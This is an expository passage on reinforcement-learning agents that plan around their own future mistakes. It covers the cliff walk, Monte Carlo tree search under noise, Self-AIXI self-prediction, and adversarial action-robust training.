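Both planners described so far have a model of the world and a list of error probabilities. A learning program needs neither if it makes its mistakes while it learns, because the mistakes then affect the payoffs it receives. These mistakes usually come from random exploration. An ε-greedy program picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest.

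After each step, the program moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards a target. The target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, and the main methods differ in how they estimate that value:

- Q-learning: R + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- SARSA: R + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the program takes next
- Expected SARSA: R + γ Σ π(a | s′) Q(s′, a), where π(a | s′) is the probability that the program takes a in s′

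Expected SARSA averages over the program's own possible actions, as the slip-adjusted equation does. SARSA uses one sampled action in each update and approaches the same average over many visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that SARSA with a fixed exploration rate converges to the values of the exploring policy, not the best policy. If exploration falls to zero while the program still tries every action often enough, SARSA converges to the optimal values, as Q-learning does.

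The standard illustration is the cliff walk. An agent on a grid four rows high and twelve columns wide starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, but stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends it back to the start. Moves always have their intended effect, so the only danger comes from the agent's own random actions.

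With ε = 0.1 and four directions to choose from, the agent makes a random step down with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025. If it walks along the edge, it passes through ten cells where such a step is fatal. Its chance of getting past all of them is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.776, so it falls on about 22% of attempts.

Q-learning finds the edge route, which is the shortest, because its targets assume that the agent will never step off. SARSA finds a longer route along the top of the grid. When the blogger smasoudrezvani, in *A Cliffhanger*, trained both for 2,000 runs with 10% exploration, SARSA settled at a return of about −25 per run and Q-learning at about −75. The gap is probably too wide, since a direct calculation for the edge route gives about −50. The same calculation for the other routes gives these averages:

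| Route | Return without random steps | Average return with 10% random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| One row further from the cliff | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top | −17 | about −22 |

A planner that accounted exactly for slips would choose the middle route, because an agent there has to make two bad steps in quick succession to fall. SARSA prefers the top route, which is slightly more cautious than its error rate justifies. This is probably because SARSA learns from single sampled actions, so a recent fall can lower its estimate for a nearly safe cell.

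Caution about slips also differs from a general dislike of risk. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses a version of the cliff walk in which the danger is part of the environment, and any sideways move along the edge has a 20% chance of sliding the agent off. The middle route is best for an agent that cares only about its average return. The paper's learning methods that give extra weight to bad outcomes take the longer route.

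Sampling a single action also makes SARSA less reliable when it learns quickly. In smasoudrezvani's tests, SARSA's return fell from −25 to −140 as the step size (how far each update moves the estimate) rose from 0.1 to 1. Expected SARSA's return stayed at −25 at every step size, which is a practical reason to average over slips whenever their probabilities are known.

smasoudrezvani found that all three methods learned the same behaviour and earned about the same return on another task, in which the agent drives a taxi and a wrong move usually adds just one step. Mistakes in this task are as easy to correct as in the two-state world with food on the sand.

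### Planners in noisy video games

Video games let researchers add slips to much larger problems. Many of the experiments compare A* with Monte Carlo tree search. A* looks for a single best path by repeatedly extending the most promising partial one. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree by simulation, spending most of its simulations on promising actions. It often judges a new position by a rollout, a simulated run in which a fixed policy, usually random choice, makes the agent's later decisions.

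Togelius (2014) described an experiment he ran with his students Emil Juul Jacobsen and Rasmus Greve on a version of *Super Mario Bros*. A* already played its simple levels almost perfectly. Plain Monte Carlo tree search played badly, but after several modifications it did as well as A*. The researchers then gave each action a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. A* lost about two-thirds of its performance, while Monte Carlo tree search lost some but played considerably better than A*. Togelius argued that A* tends to produce brittle plans that work only if every step goes as intended.

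The Mario result shows that one planner copes with slips better than another, but not whether a planner does better when it expects them. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues came closer to answering this in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*. They ran six planners on four arcade-style games, 500 times per game. Each planner had 40 milliseconds to choose an action, using a simulator to try out possible moves. A different, random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.25. The researchers added this noise to both the game and the simulator, to the game alone, or to the simulator alone. The table gives the average percentage of games won.

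| Planner | No noise | Game and simulator | Game only | Simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMCTS | 82.5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| YBCRIBER | 89.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| OLETS | 89.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
| Return42 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| RHGA | 78.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
| YOLOBOT | 72.7 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 82.2 | 55.3 | 46.9 | 63.9 |

When the game was noisy, all six planners won more often if their simulator included the noise. The average gain was 8.4 percentage points, which is the best direct evidence here that allowing for one's slips helps. But most of the damage from the noise remained, because planning for slips does not prevent them.

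OLMCTS, a basic form of Monte Carlo tree search, did best in every noisy condition. It estimates an action's value by averaging many simulations that continue with random moves, so its estimates already reflected poor later choices before the researchers added noise. Averaging is only part of the explanation, because OLETS also builds a tree from sampled sequences of actions, but without random rollouts, and it won fewer than half its games whenever the game was noisy.

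Pérez-Liébana and colleagues conclude that planners cope better with noise in the simulator alone than in the game alone, since they won 63.9% of games in the first case and 46.9% in the second. But a noisy game is harder to win even with a perfect simulator, so a fairer test keeps the game the same and changes only the simulator. By this measure, wrongly including noise in the simulator did more harm than wrongly leaving it out. Including it lowered the win rate by 18.3 points in the noise-free game, while leaving it out lowered the win rate by 8.4 points in the noisy game.

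Some of that harm may come from noise in the simulator rather than excessive caution. A noisy simulator gives a different result each time, so a planner needs more simulations to tell a good action from a lucky one, and 40 milliseconds may not be enough. RHGA, for instance, evolves sequences of seven actions and scores each by the state it leads to, so a poor sequence can win because of a lucky slip. The experiment can't separate this problem from the effect of false self-doubt on the choice itself.

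### Noise that disappears when the agent acts

The slip-adjusted equation gives the right answer if the agent will slip at the assumed rate when it carries out the plan. Programs also act randomly to explore while they are learning, and they use random rollouts during a search to judge positions with little compute. If the agent will not act randomly when it carries out the plan, allowing for this noise makes the plan too cautious.

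If exploration is switched off after training in the cliff walk, the Q-learning agent takes the edge route and scores −13. The SARSA agent takes the top route and scores −17, four points lower, because it still avoids a risk that is no longer there. If the random steps come from a fault in the controller instead of exploration, they continue after training, and the edge route scores about 28 points lower than the top one. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the randomness will still be there when the agent acts.

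A program can also reduce its exploration gradually. When smasoudrezvani lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over 2,000 runs, Q-learning eventually overtook SARSA. With 1% random steps, the edge route averages about −16 and the top route about −17.5, but the middle route is still slightly better than both. The edge route becomes the best only when fewer than about 0.75% of steps are random, which makes the chance of a fatal step less than 0.2% in each cell.

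Random rollouts can distort a plan much more, because they pick every action beyond the search tree at random. In the ten-step example, if each choice offers two actions, a random rollout gets all ten right about once in a thousand tries. A planner relying on these rollouts would value continuing at about 0.001 and take the sure 0.8, even if it would make no mistakes when acting. A deeper search reduces the error, because the planner then chooses more of the later actions deliberately.

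Togelius and his students saw the same effect in their early Mario player, which hesitated in front of pipes and cannons instead of jumping. The level was too long to simulate to the end, so each rollout lasted only about six actions. The researchers suspected that when random actions followed, jumping had a worse average outcome than standing still, although its best outcome was much better. They then valued each position as a mixture of the average over its possible continuations and the value of the best one, with about 20% of the weight on the best. The new player was bolder and scored higher. The researchers found the 20% by trial and error, so it corrects for pessimistic rollouts but does not estimate how often the player would choose well.

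OLMCTS did not suffer this kind of harm in the arcade games, where it won 83.1% of its games with noise in the simulator alone and 82.5% with no noise. Random rollouts distort a choice when they lower the value of one option more than the others, which happens when that option, like Mario's jump, depends more heavily on what the agent does next.

More often, the noise is real but the planner assumes the wrong rate for it. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) studies this with an agent crossing a frozen lake full of holes. The true probability of slipping was 1%, 10%, 20% or 30%, while the planner assumed values from 1% to 60%. These slips come from the ice rather than the agent's choices, and in the main test they could carry the agent up to eight cells. A planner that treats slips in its own choices as chance events would have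 the same problem if it assumed the wrong error rate.

Massas and Indelman's planner, CAR-MCTS, considers every set of transition probabilities within a certain distance of the assumed ones and plans for the least favourable set. Across 500 runs per setting, its success rate was the highest or close to it, and fell less than the other planners' as the gap between the assumed and true probabilities grew. On a smaller lake, they also checked how often each planner chose the action that was optimal under the true probabilities. CAR-MCTS did so more often than the others over nearly the whole range, so its success did not depend on lucky slides.

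However, planning for unfavourable probabilities did not always improve results. Another robust method, Robust Sparse Sampling, used about 10 to 73 times as many simulated moves and often did no better than ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) developed another robust version of tree search for cases where the simulator differs from the real world. They prove that the error in its value estimates shrinks with the number of simulations at a rate comparable to the standard method's.

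In the frozen-lake tests, Massas and Indelman gave CAR-MCTS the smallest margin of uncertainty that still included the true probabilities, which they knew because they had set them. An agent that is unsure of its own error rate has to choose the margin without that knowledge, so it can still be overconfident or too cautious.

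## Simulating the future self

An error rate is a crude description of the future agent because it leaves out how that agent decides. A planner with a model of its own decision-making can instead simulate each available action, let the model make every later choice, and take the action with the best results. The plan can still go wrong if the real future agent is either worse or better than the simulated one.

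### Rollouts

The simplest self-model is a single fixed policy, known as the base policy. To choose an action in state s, the planner does the following:

1. Simulate taking one of the available actions.
2. Let the base policy make all later choices, and add up the discounted payoffs.
3. Repeat this many times for each action and average the totals, because chance events make the runs differ.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

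The base policy can be a rule of thumb, random choice, or something the agent learned earlier. If the averages are exact, an agent that chooses this way does at least as well as one that follows the base policy, however bad the base policy is.

To see why, let π be the base policy. Let Vπ(s) be the value of s when π makes every choice, and Qπ(s, a) the value of taking action a once and then leaving everything to π. Vπ(s) is an average of Qπ(s, a) over the actions π might take, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So if π′ is the policy of running rollouts at every choice,

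Vπ(s) ≤ maxₐ Qπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, π′(s))

Following π′ for one step and π afterward therefore cannot lower the value. The same inequality holds in whatever state comes next, so following π′ for a second step cannot lower it either. Repeating this argument extends π′ to every step, so Vπ(s) ≤ Vπ′(s) in every state.

Averages over a limited number of simulations contain errors. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the chosen action is at most 2δ worse than the best one. These losses can add up over later choices, but the rollout policy is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) worse than the base policy.

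By the same argument, if the agent's real later choices are at least as good as the base policy's in every state, the action it picks is worth at least Vπ(s). This guarantee therefore still holds when the self-model is too pessimistic, but not when it is too optimistic. In the ten-step example, the overconfident agent gave up a sure 0.8 for an average of 0.599.

However, the guaranteed minimum can be far below what the agent could have achieved. The table shows how three simulated agents would perform in the ten-step example, with two actions at each choice.

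| Simulated later agent | Estimated value of going on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.001 | take 0.8 |
| Base policy that is right 95% of the time | 0.599 | take 0.8 |
| The same base policy, with rollouts at every choice | 1 | go on |

Suppose the base policy's errors are errors of judgement, and the agent always carries out the action it decides on. If this agent went on and ran rollouts at each of the ten choices, they would average 0 for the wrong action and at least 0.63 for the right one, so it would get all ten right and receive 1. But it takes the 0.8 at the start, because its rollouts there simulate the base policy alone and leave out the planning it would do at every later step.

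The planner could correct this by simulating an agent that runs its own rollouts, as in the last row. With 100 simulations per action, each of the ten later choices would need 200 simulations. One simulated run would therefore need 2,000, and 100 runs would need 200,000. If the simulated agent also simulated an agent that runs rollouts, the number of simulations would multiply again.

### Tree search

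Monte Carlo tree search improves the simulated agent more cheaply, by reusing what earlier simulations found. Each simulation adds a new state to the tree, and the planner records how often it has tried each action in the stored states and what the average payoff was. Within the tree, it usually chooses the action with the highest score

average payoff + c √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, n is the number that took this action there, and c is a constant. The second term makes the planner return now and then to actions it has rarely tried.

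At first, nearly all the later choices in a simulation are random because they lie beyond the tree. As the tree grows, recorded results guide more of these choices, and the simulated agent plays better. With unlimited simulations, the average results approach the values of optimal play.

But a very weak simulated agent can delay this for a long time. In the ten-step example, where random rollouts almost never succeed, the planner uses nearly all its simulations on the sure 0.8. With c = √2, a common setting, it tries going on only about 43 times in a million simulations, and the chance that even one of those tries succeeds is about 4%. The planner's low estimate of its later choices keeps it from running the simulations that would correct that estimate.

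A better starting policy helps, and many programs get one by training a model to imitate the choices their search produces. The model then guides the next search, which produces better choices to imitate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called Self-AIXI as the extreme case, because its self-model replaces the search entirely.

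### From AIXI to Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments start with more weight. After each action, the agent receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward, and shifts weight towards the environments that made that percept most probable.

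Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, and let ξ(e | h, a) be the weighted average of the probabilities that all these environments give to percept e after action a. AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ maxₐ′ Q(hae, a′)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history with the new action and percept added. The factor 1 − γ sets the scale so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total. This is the Bellman equation with histories in place of states. AIXI is unsure about everything in its surroundings, but it takes for granted that it will always choose the best action later. No computer could run it, because, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, it sums over infinitely many models and searches every possible sequence of actions.

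Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Marcus Hutter and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It predicts its own actions in the way AIXI predicts percepts. It has a list of policies it might be following, each with a weight w(π | h), and averages their predictions:

ζ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) π(a | h)

After the agent takes action a, it multiplies the weight of each policy by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h), so policies that expected the action gain weight. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest value of

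Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [(1 − γ) r + γ Σ ζ(a′ | hae) Q(hae, a′)]

Self-AIXI differs from AIXI only in averaging over its predicted future actions instead of taking the maximum. It is therefore a rollout planner that computes exact averages and learns its base policy from its own past actions.

A mixture of policies can hold more information than a single error rate. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it is careful, choosing correctly 99% of the time, or sloppy, choosing correctly 80% of the time. After ten correct choices, the probability that it is careful rises from 50% to about 89%, and the predicted chance that its next choice is correct is 97%. If the agent assumed a fixed error rate of 3%, it would value going on in the ten-step example at about 0.74 and take the 0.8 instead. Using the mixture, it would value going on at about 0.82 and go on, because it is probably careful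 and a careful agent gets all ten steps right about 90% of the time.

There is good reason to hope that Self-AIXI will learn to act optimally. If its self-model correctly predicted its action in every possible situation, Q(h, a) would be the true value of taking action a and then following its own policy. Since Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest Q, changing its action in any single situation could not improve its policy. A policy that can't be improved this way satisfies the Bellman equation and is therefore optimal.

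### Including oneself among the possibilities

The self-model can learn to predict the agent only if the agent's real policy is on its list. Game theorists call this kind of condition a grain of truth, meaning that the learner must give the true hypothesis some positive weight. The condition is hard to meet in self-prediction. If the list contains all computable policies, Self-AIXI is not on it, because Self-AIXI averages over the whole infinite list and no ordinary program can do that. Adding Self-AIXI to the list changes the average and so changes Self-AIXI.

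Self-prediction can also lead to contradiction. If a program is designed to get a prediction of which of two actions it will take and then take the other, any definite prediction will be wrong. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. The program then takes each action half the time, and since neither action is more likely, neither answer is wrong.

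Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a list of policies that includes a version of Self-AIXI based on that same list. They do this first for environments whose probabilities an ordinary program can approximate to any precision, and then for environments that may also use the oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but with no way to tell how close each guess is.

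These theorems show that consistent self-prediction is possible, which Catt and colleagues had assumed without constructing an example, but they do not show that Self-AIXI learns to act well. A grain of truth ensures that the agent comes to predict what it actually does. Planning also requires predicting what it would do after actions it never takes, and its record contains no direct evidence about those. Catt and colleagues assumed that the self-model is sensible in such cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown this to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

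### Pessimism that confirms itself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that it can fail. They were studying agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict, mainly to explain how similar agents might cooperate. Their counterexample applies to these agents and to Self-AIXI, which predicts itself and its environment separately.

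The environment offers two actions, "up" and "down". In the version for Self-AIXI, the rewards at each step are as follows:

- R, a number between 0 and 1, if the agent has chosen up at every step so far
- 1, if it has chosen down at this step and the one before
- 0 in all other cases

Let γ be 0.9 and R be 0.85. Always choosing up is worth 0.85. Always choosing down yields 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9, so always choosing down is the better policy.

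Now suppose the agent knows these rules but its self-model always predicts up. If it chooses up, it expects to keep choosing up, for a value of 0.85. If it chooses down, it gets nothing now and expects to return to up at the next step. But a single down permanently ends the reward for up, so it expects 0 forever. So it chooses up, as the self-model predicted, and faces the same calculation at the next step.

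The agent wrongly predicts what it would do after choosing down. Once it had chosen down, a second down would bring an immediate reward of 1 and up would bring nothing, so it would keep choosing down at every later step. It avoids this better course because it expects to abandon it. Meulemans and colleagues write that the planner does not "trust its future self" to go on doing the right thing.

Planning further ahead does not solve the problem in general. Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment for an agent that chooses its next k actions itself and uses the self-model only after that. The reward of 1 requires k + 1 downs in a row, so it arrives one step after the agent's own planning ends. They set R below γ^k, which makes down the better policy, but above γ^(k+1), so that the planner still prefers up. The agent then receives R at every step when it could eventually have received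 1. In the version with R = 0.85, an agent with the same self-model would need to plan 29 steps itself before down looked better, and it would still fail in an environment with a longer wait.

Self-AIXI can revise its self-model, so the proof also has to show that learning does not fix the problem. That depends on the prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the reference machine that runs it, which is in effect a choice of programming language, and the theory doesn't single out one machine as correct. Meulemans and colleagues design a machine on which very short programs produce both the always-up policy and the true environment. The agent therefore begins almost certain of both. It is right about the environment, and each time it chooses up, it gets more evidence for the always-up policy.

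Imagining a down could still break the pattern of always choosing up. The always-up policy gives down a probability of zero, so an agent that considers choosing down must also consider that it is following some other policy, perhaps one that would keep choosing down. Meulemans and colleagues therefore add a modified copy of every other program, which behaves like the original until it has chosen k downs in a row and then chooses up forever. On their machine, the copies are much shorter than the originals. A copy that is 8 bits shorter gets at least 256 times the weight, which is enough to make the self-model at least 99% sure of returning to up after k downs, whatever kind of agent it imagines being.

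Earlier work had shown that a bad prior could trap AIXI itself. *AIXIjs* (2017) states that for any computable policy that keeps earning more than some small amount, there is a "dogmatic" prior under which following that policy is always the only optimal choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that even doing nothing can rank as nearly the most intelligent policy under a suitable prior. Those priors make the agent wrong about the world (for instance, it may believe that any departure from the policy leads to disaster), whereas in the up-and-down example the agent is wrong only about itself.

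The loss can also be larger than in the example. Self-AIXI estimates the value of down at close to 0, so with a sufficiently dogmatic prior it would keep choosing up even if R were 0.01.

The theorem refutes the conjecture of Catt and colleagues that self-models are sensible about untried actions in all but exotic cases, since the prior belongs to the standard family and the agent can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. The reference machine is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that Self-AIXI would fail with an ordinary one. But the mechanism doesn't require a contrived machine. An agent that has only ever chosen the safe option has no record of how it handles the alternative, so its initial beliefs about that don't change.

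Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents come to act almost optimally, judged by their own beliefs, if their planning depth grows without limit and their calculation errors shrink to zero. Such agents rely on their self-model only beyond the planning depth, and as that point moves further into the future, discounting makes the self-model's predictions matter less and less.

### Exploration as a repair

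A less demanding remedy is to make the agent occasionally try actions it would otherwise avoid. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) add ε-greedy exploration to Self-AIXI, so that it picks a random action with probability τ. They show that the agent is asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that the gap between the best value still available and the value of its own policy eventually stays below a small limit, ε.

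Their argument has four parts:

1. If the true environment and the agent's own policy both have positive weight, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that the agent's predictions about its whole future become accurate.
2. Exploration gives every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. No finite sequence of actions is impossible, so the agent cannot remain badly wrong about what it would do after an unusual choice while being right about its future as a whole.
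3. Since its predicted values are now nearly correct even after unusual choices, the agent comes within about 2τ of the best single action there, and the 2τ comes from exploration itself.
4. The total shortfall at one step is at most the loss from that step's choice plus γ times the expected shortfall at the next step. Adding up these losses gives a limit of 2τ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an exploration rate of 1% limits the eventual shortfall to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rate of 0.1% limits it to 0.02. Kim and Lee prove the steps specific to Self-AIXI and take the rest almost unchanged from their proof for another agent.

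In the up-and-down example, an exploration rate of 1% makes the agent choose down at random about once every 200 steps. That choice ends the reward for up. The agent then finds that a second down gives an immediate reward, chooses it, and gains evidence that it can keep choosing down.

The result requires a finite set of actions, discounting at least as fast as a geometric series, and a grain of truth for both the environment and the exploring agent's policy. Reflective oracles can supply the grain of truth. The result does not require the assumption about untried actions that Catt and colleagues needed.

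The guarantee does not account for the lasting harm exploration can do, because the shortfall compares the agent with the best it can still do from its present position. Suppose choosing down once led to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that explores 1% of the time would have a more than 99% chance of choosing down within 1,000 steps. Its shortfall would then be zero, since no policy could do better from there. An agent that faces choices it cannot undo, as in the ten-step example, therefore needs a safer way to test its self-model, such as practising in a simulator.

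The guarantee also doesn't cover how long the agent will take to learn. For a hypothetical sequence of ten actions, with two options each time and 1% exploration, the proof multiplies the error in the agent's general predictions by 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. An agent may learn much faster than this worst case.

### When the real self is better than the simulated one

Random exploration corrects an agent's self-model by providing evidence about its own conduct. If the evidence comes from someone less capable instead, the agent can remain too pessimistic. Kim and Lee prove this for AIQI, the main agent in their paper. AIQI doesn't have separate models of the world and itself. It uses its history to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The predicted reward depends on the agent's later choices, so AIQI accounts for them without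 predicting any of them individually.

When AIQI learns from its own actions, it has the same kind of guarantee as the exploring Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee then consider what happens when another policy generates the history, using a task much like the ten-step example. In a version with ten steps, an agent can begin with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.3 at the end of the round, or begin a run of ten correct actions that gives a reward of 1 if it completes them all and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy that generated the history completes only 15% of the runs it begins. AIQI then learns that beginning a run is worth 0.15, so it chooses the safe action.

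AIQI treats the other policy's mistakes as a forecast of its own, yet it would have done much better than the record suggests. Once it had begun a run, each correct action would have had some chance of leading to 1 and each wrong action none, so it would have chosen correctly throughout, apart from occasional exploration.

An agent that plans from its own past record can make the same mistake if it has since improved. It may also have more information later than it has now. Suppose a prize of 1 is in one of two boxes, and the agent can take a sure 0.7 or go to the boxes, where a label identifies the right one with 95% accuracy. If the planner simulates its future self choosing with only its current knowledge, it values going to the boxes at 0.5 and takes the 0.7, but going is worth 0.95 if the agent will read the label. A planner can correct this error by simulating the observations as well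 as the choices, as AIXI and Self-AIXI do.

A future self who will have more time to think is harder to simulate. A chess player with one minute to think now cannot work out which move she will find later, when she has an hour. Any agent that expects to become a better reasoner has the same difficulty. If it could predict all of its future self's choices accurately, it could make those choices now and would already be just as good. Researchers call the problem of planning around such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Reflective oracles do not remove this problem, because they give the present and future agent the same unlimited ability to reason.

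The agent may still be able to predict how well its later choices will turn out. The chess player doesn't know which moves she will find, but she may know that she wins about 70% of similar positions when she has an hour on the clock. She can use that figure as the value of reaching the position. AIQI similarly predicts rewards and leaves the later actions unspecified. However, if the chess player's record came from easier positions or weaker opponents, the figure would make her overconfident.

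Without such a record, a planner can still find limits on the value of an option. The standard calculation, which assumes perfect later choices, gives an upper limit if the planner's model of the world is correct. Simulating a base policy that the real agent will at least match in every state gives a lower limit. In the ten-step example, a base policy that is right 95% of the time puts the value of continuing between 0.599 and 1. The agent can therefore reject a sure payoff of 0.5 without estimating how much better it is than the simulated agent. The sure payoff in the example is 0.8, which falls between the limits, so the agent has to estimate how much its later thinking will add. Continuing is better if that thinking will raise its accuracy at each choice from 95% to at least about 98%.

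## Worst-case slips and conservative planning

An agent may know how often it makes mistakes but not which ones it will make. A chess player can work out from her past games that she misplays about one move in twenty-five, but she can't tell whether the next bad move will lose her a pawn or the queen. The slip-adjusted equation needs a probability for each possible slip. A cautious planner that lacks these probabilities can assume that every slip will be the worst one available. This applies worst-case planning to the agent's own actions, and it leads to different choices from worst-case planning about the world.

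### An adversary who sometimes takes over

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models of this kind. In the first, the agent's chosen action goes ahead with probability 1 − α. With probability α an adversary acts in its place and picks whatever will cost the agent most in the long run. In the notation used so far, the value of a state is

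V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s, a) + α minₐ Q(s, a)

Here α serves as the error rate. The equation differs from the earlier one only in that the value of the worst action replaces D(s), the average value of the actions a slip would produce. The adversary can intervene again at every later step, so the values inside Q are also lower.

An agent in this model never needs to randomize. Its choice affects only the first term and the adversary's choice affects only the second, so the agent can ignore the adversary when it picks its current action and take the one with the highest Q. Mixing actions would give it an average of their Q values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Because the two choices affect separate terms, it also makes no difference which side commits first.

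The separation also makes the model easy to solve. In each round, Tessler and colleagues hold the adversary's policy fixed and solve an ordinary MDP to find the agent's best reply, then switch the adversary to the most damaging action in each state. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 rounds are enough to cut it to a tenth.

However, the adversary can choose any action, whatever the agent was aiming at, while real slips are often more limited. In the earlier row of three buttons, worth 9, 10 and −50, it was best to aim at the left one, because a slip could land only on a neighbouring button. With α = 0.1, aiming left is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1 under the adversarial model, and aiming at the middle is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. An agent using this model therefore aims at the middle button, from which real slips can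 reach the −50. Assuming the worst about every slip makes the agent's choice more dangerous here, because in the model, aiming further from the bad button doesn't reduce the chance of hitting it.

### An adversary who nudges every action

The second model is for actions that vary continuously, such as the force a motor applies. The adversary now interferes at every step but controls only a fixed share of the result. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the action that takes effect is (1 − α)a + αb. The agent looks for the policy π that achieves

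V(s) = max over π of min over b of E[Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb)]

where E is the average over the actions a that π might produce.

In this model the best policy may have to be random. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action that takes effect. Without interference, 1 and −1 both earn 1. Now let α be 0.1, so that the action that takes effect is 0.9 times the agent's choice plus 0.1 times the adversary's. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. If the agent tosses a fair coin between 1 and −1, the adversary doesn't know which way to push. When the adversary chooses b, the average reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², which is lowest when b is 0, so the coin toss guarantees an average of at least 0.81.

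The gain from randomizing depends on an opponent who knows the agent's policy and adapts to it, and an agent's own slips don't adapt this way. If the nudges had fixed, known probabilities, the agent could average over them, and some single action would be at least as good as any mixture.

Tessler and colleagues compare the first model to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than its designers assumed. Others have applied the same equations to human behaviour. *Neetyabhas* (2026) uses the second model for public health policy, where α stands for the influence of people who act against the policymaker's directive, such as those who break a lockdown. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, mention patients who forget their medicine or take too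 much of it. In a doctor's plan, a forgotten dose is like an equipment failure, and it counts as the planner's own slip only if the patient made the plan.

### Training against the adversary

In 2019 Tessler and colleagues tested both models on simulated robots that had to walk, hop or balance. They trained one neural network to control the robot and another to act as the adversary, while a third estimated the value of the mixture of the two. They chose their settings on a one-legged hopper and then applied them to the other robots. For the adversary that takes over, α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best on the hopper. Small changes in the settings could radically change the results with the adversary that nudges.

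In most tasks, both kinds of training beat the standard algorithm, DDPG, when the testers changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones. The robots also did better when nothing interfered with them. That second result is little evidence that allowing for one's own slips helps, since an agent that never slips can't gain from doing so. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as regularization, discouraging the network from relying on details of its training. It also makes the robot try actions it would otherwise have missed. On the hopper, training against the adversary that takes over beat the standard algorithm even without the random exploration that such programs normally need.

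Agents trained against the adversary that takes over did worse than ordinary ones on a task where the robot has to keep a pole upright on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the hopper may not have suited this task. They also suggest that an adversary that is too strong can stop the agent from ever balancing the pole, which leaves it no way to learn which actions are better.

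These experiments lacked the theory's guarantees, because neural networks only approximate the best replies. Liu and colleagues returned to problems with a limited number of states and actions, where they could prove how much experience an agent needs. Their algorithm, ARRLC, starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities. In each round of practice it does the following:

1. It keeps two estimates of the value of every action, one optimistic and one pessimistic.
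2. At each step, it takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate with probability 1 − α. Otherwise it plays the adversary and takes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate.
3. It updates its record of rewards and transitions, then recalculates both estimates backwards from the last step.
4. It reports the gap between the two estimates at the start, which limits how far its current policy can be from the best one.

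When δ is small, the number of rounds needed to come within δ of the best worst-case value grows in proportion to SAH³/δ², apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a round. Doubling H therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed by about eight. No algorithm can improve on this rate even for ordinary MDPs, so planning for worst-case slips takes essentially no more rounds than planning without slips. General methods for two-player games also solve the problem, but they need more rounds by a factor of A or H².

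Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on the cliff walk and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They trained it with α = 0.2, then replaced some of its actions with random ones or with a fixed harmful one (a step down in the cliff walk). ARRLC generally received much more reward than a similar algorithm that did not account for slips. The direction of the slips matters a lot in the cliff walk. With 10% random steps, an agent on the edge route gets past the cliff with probability 0.776, but if all of those slips were steps down, the probability would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349.

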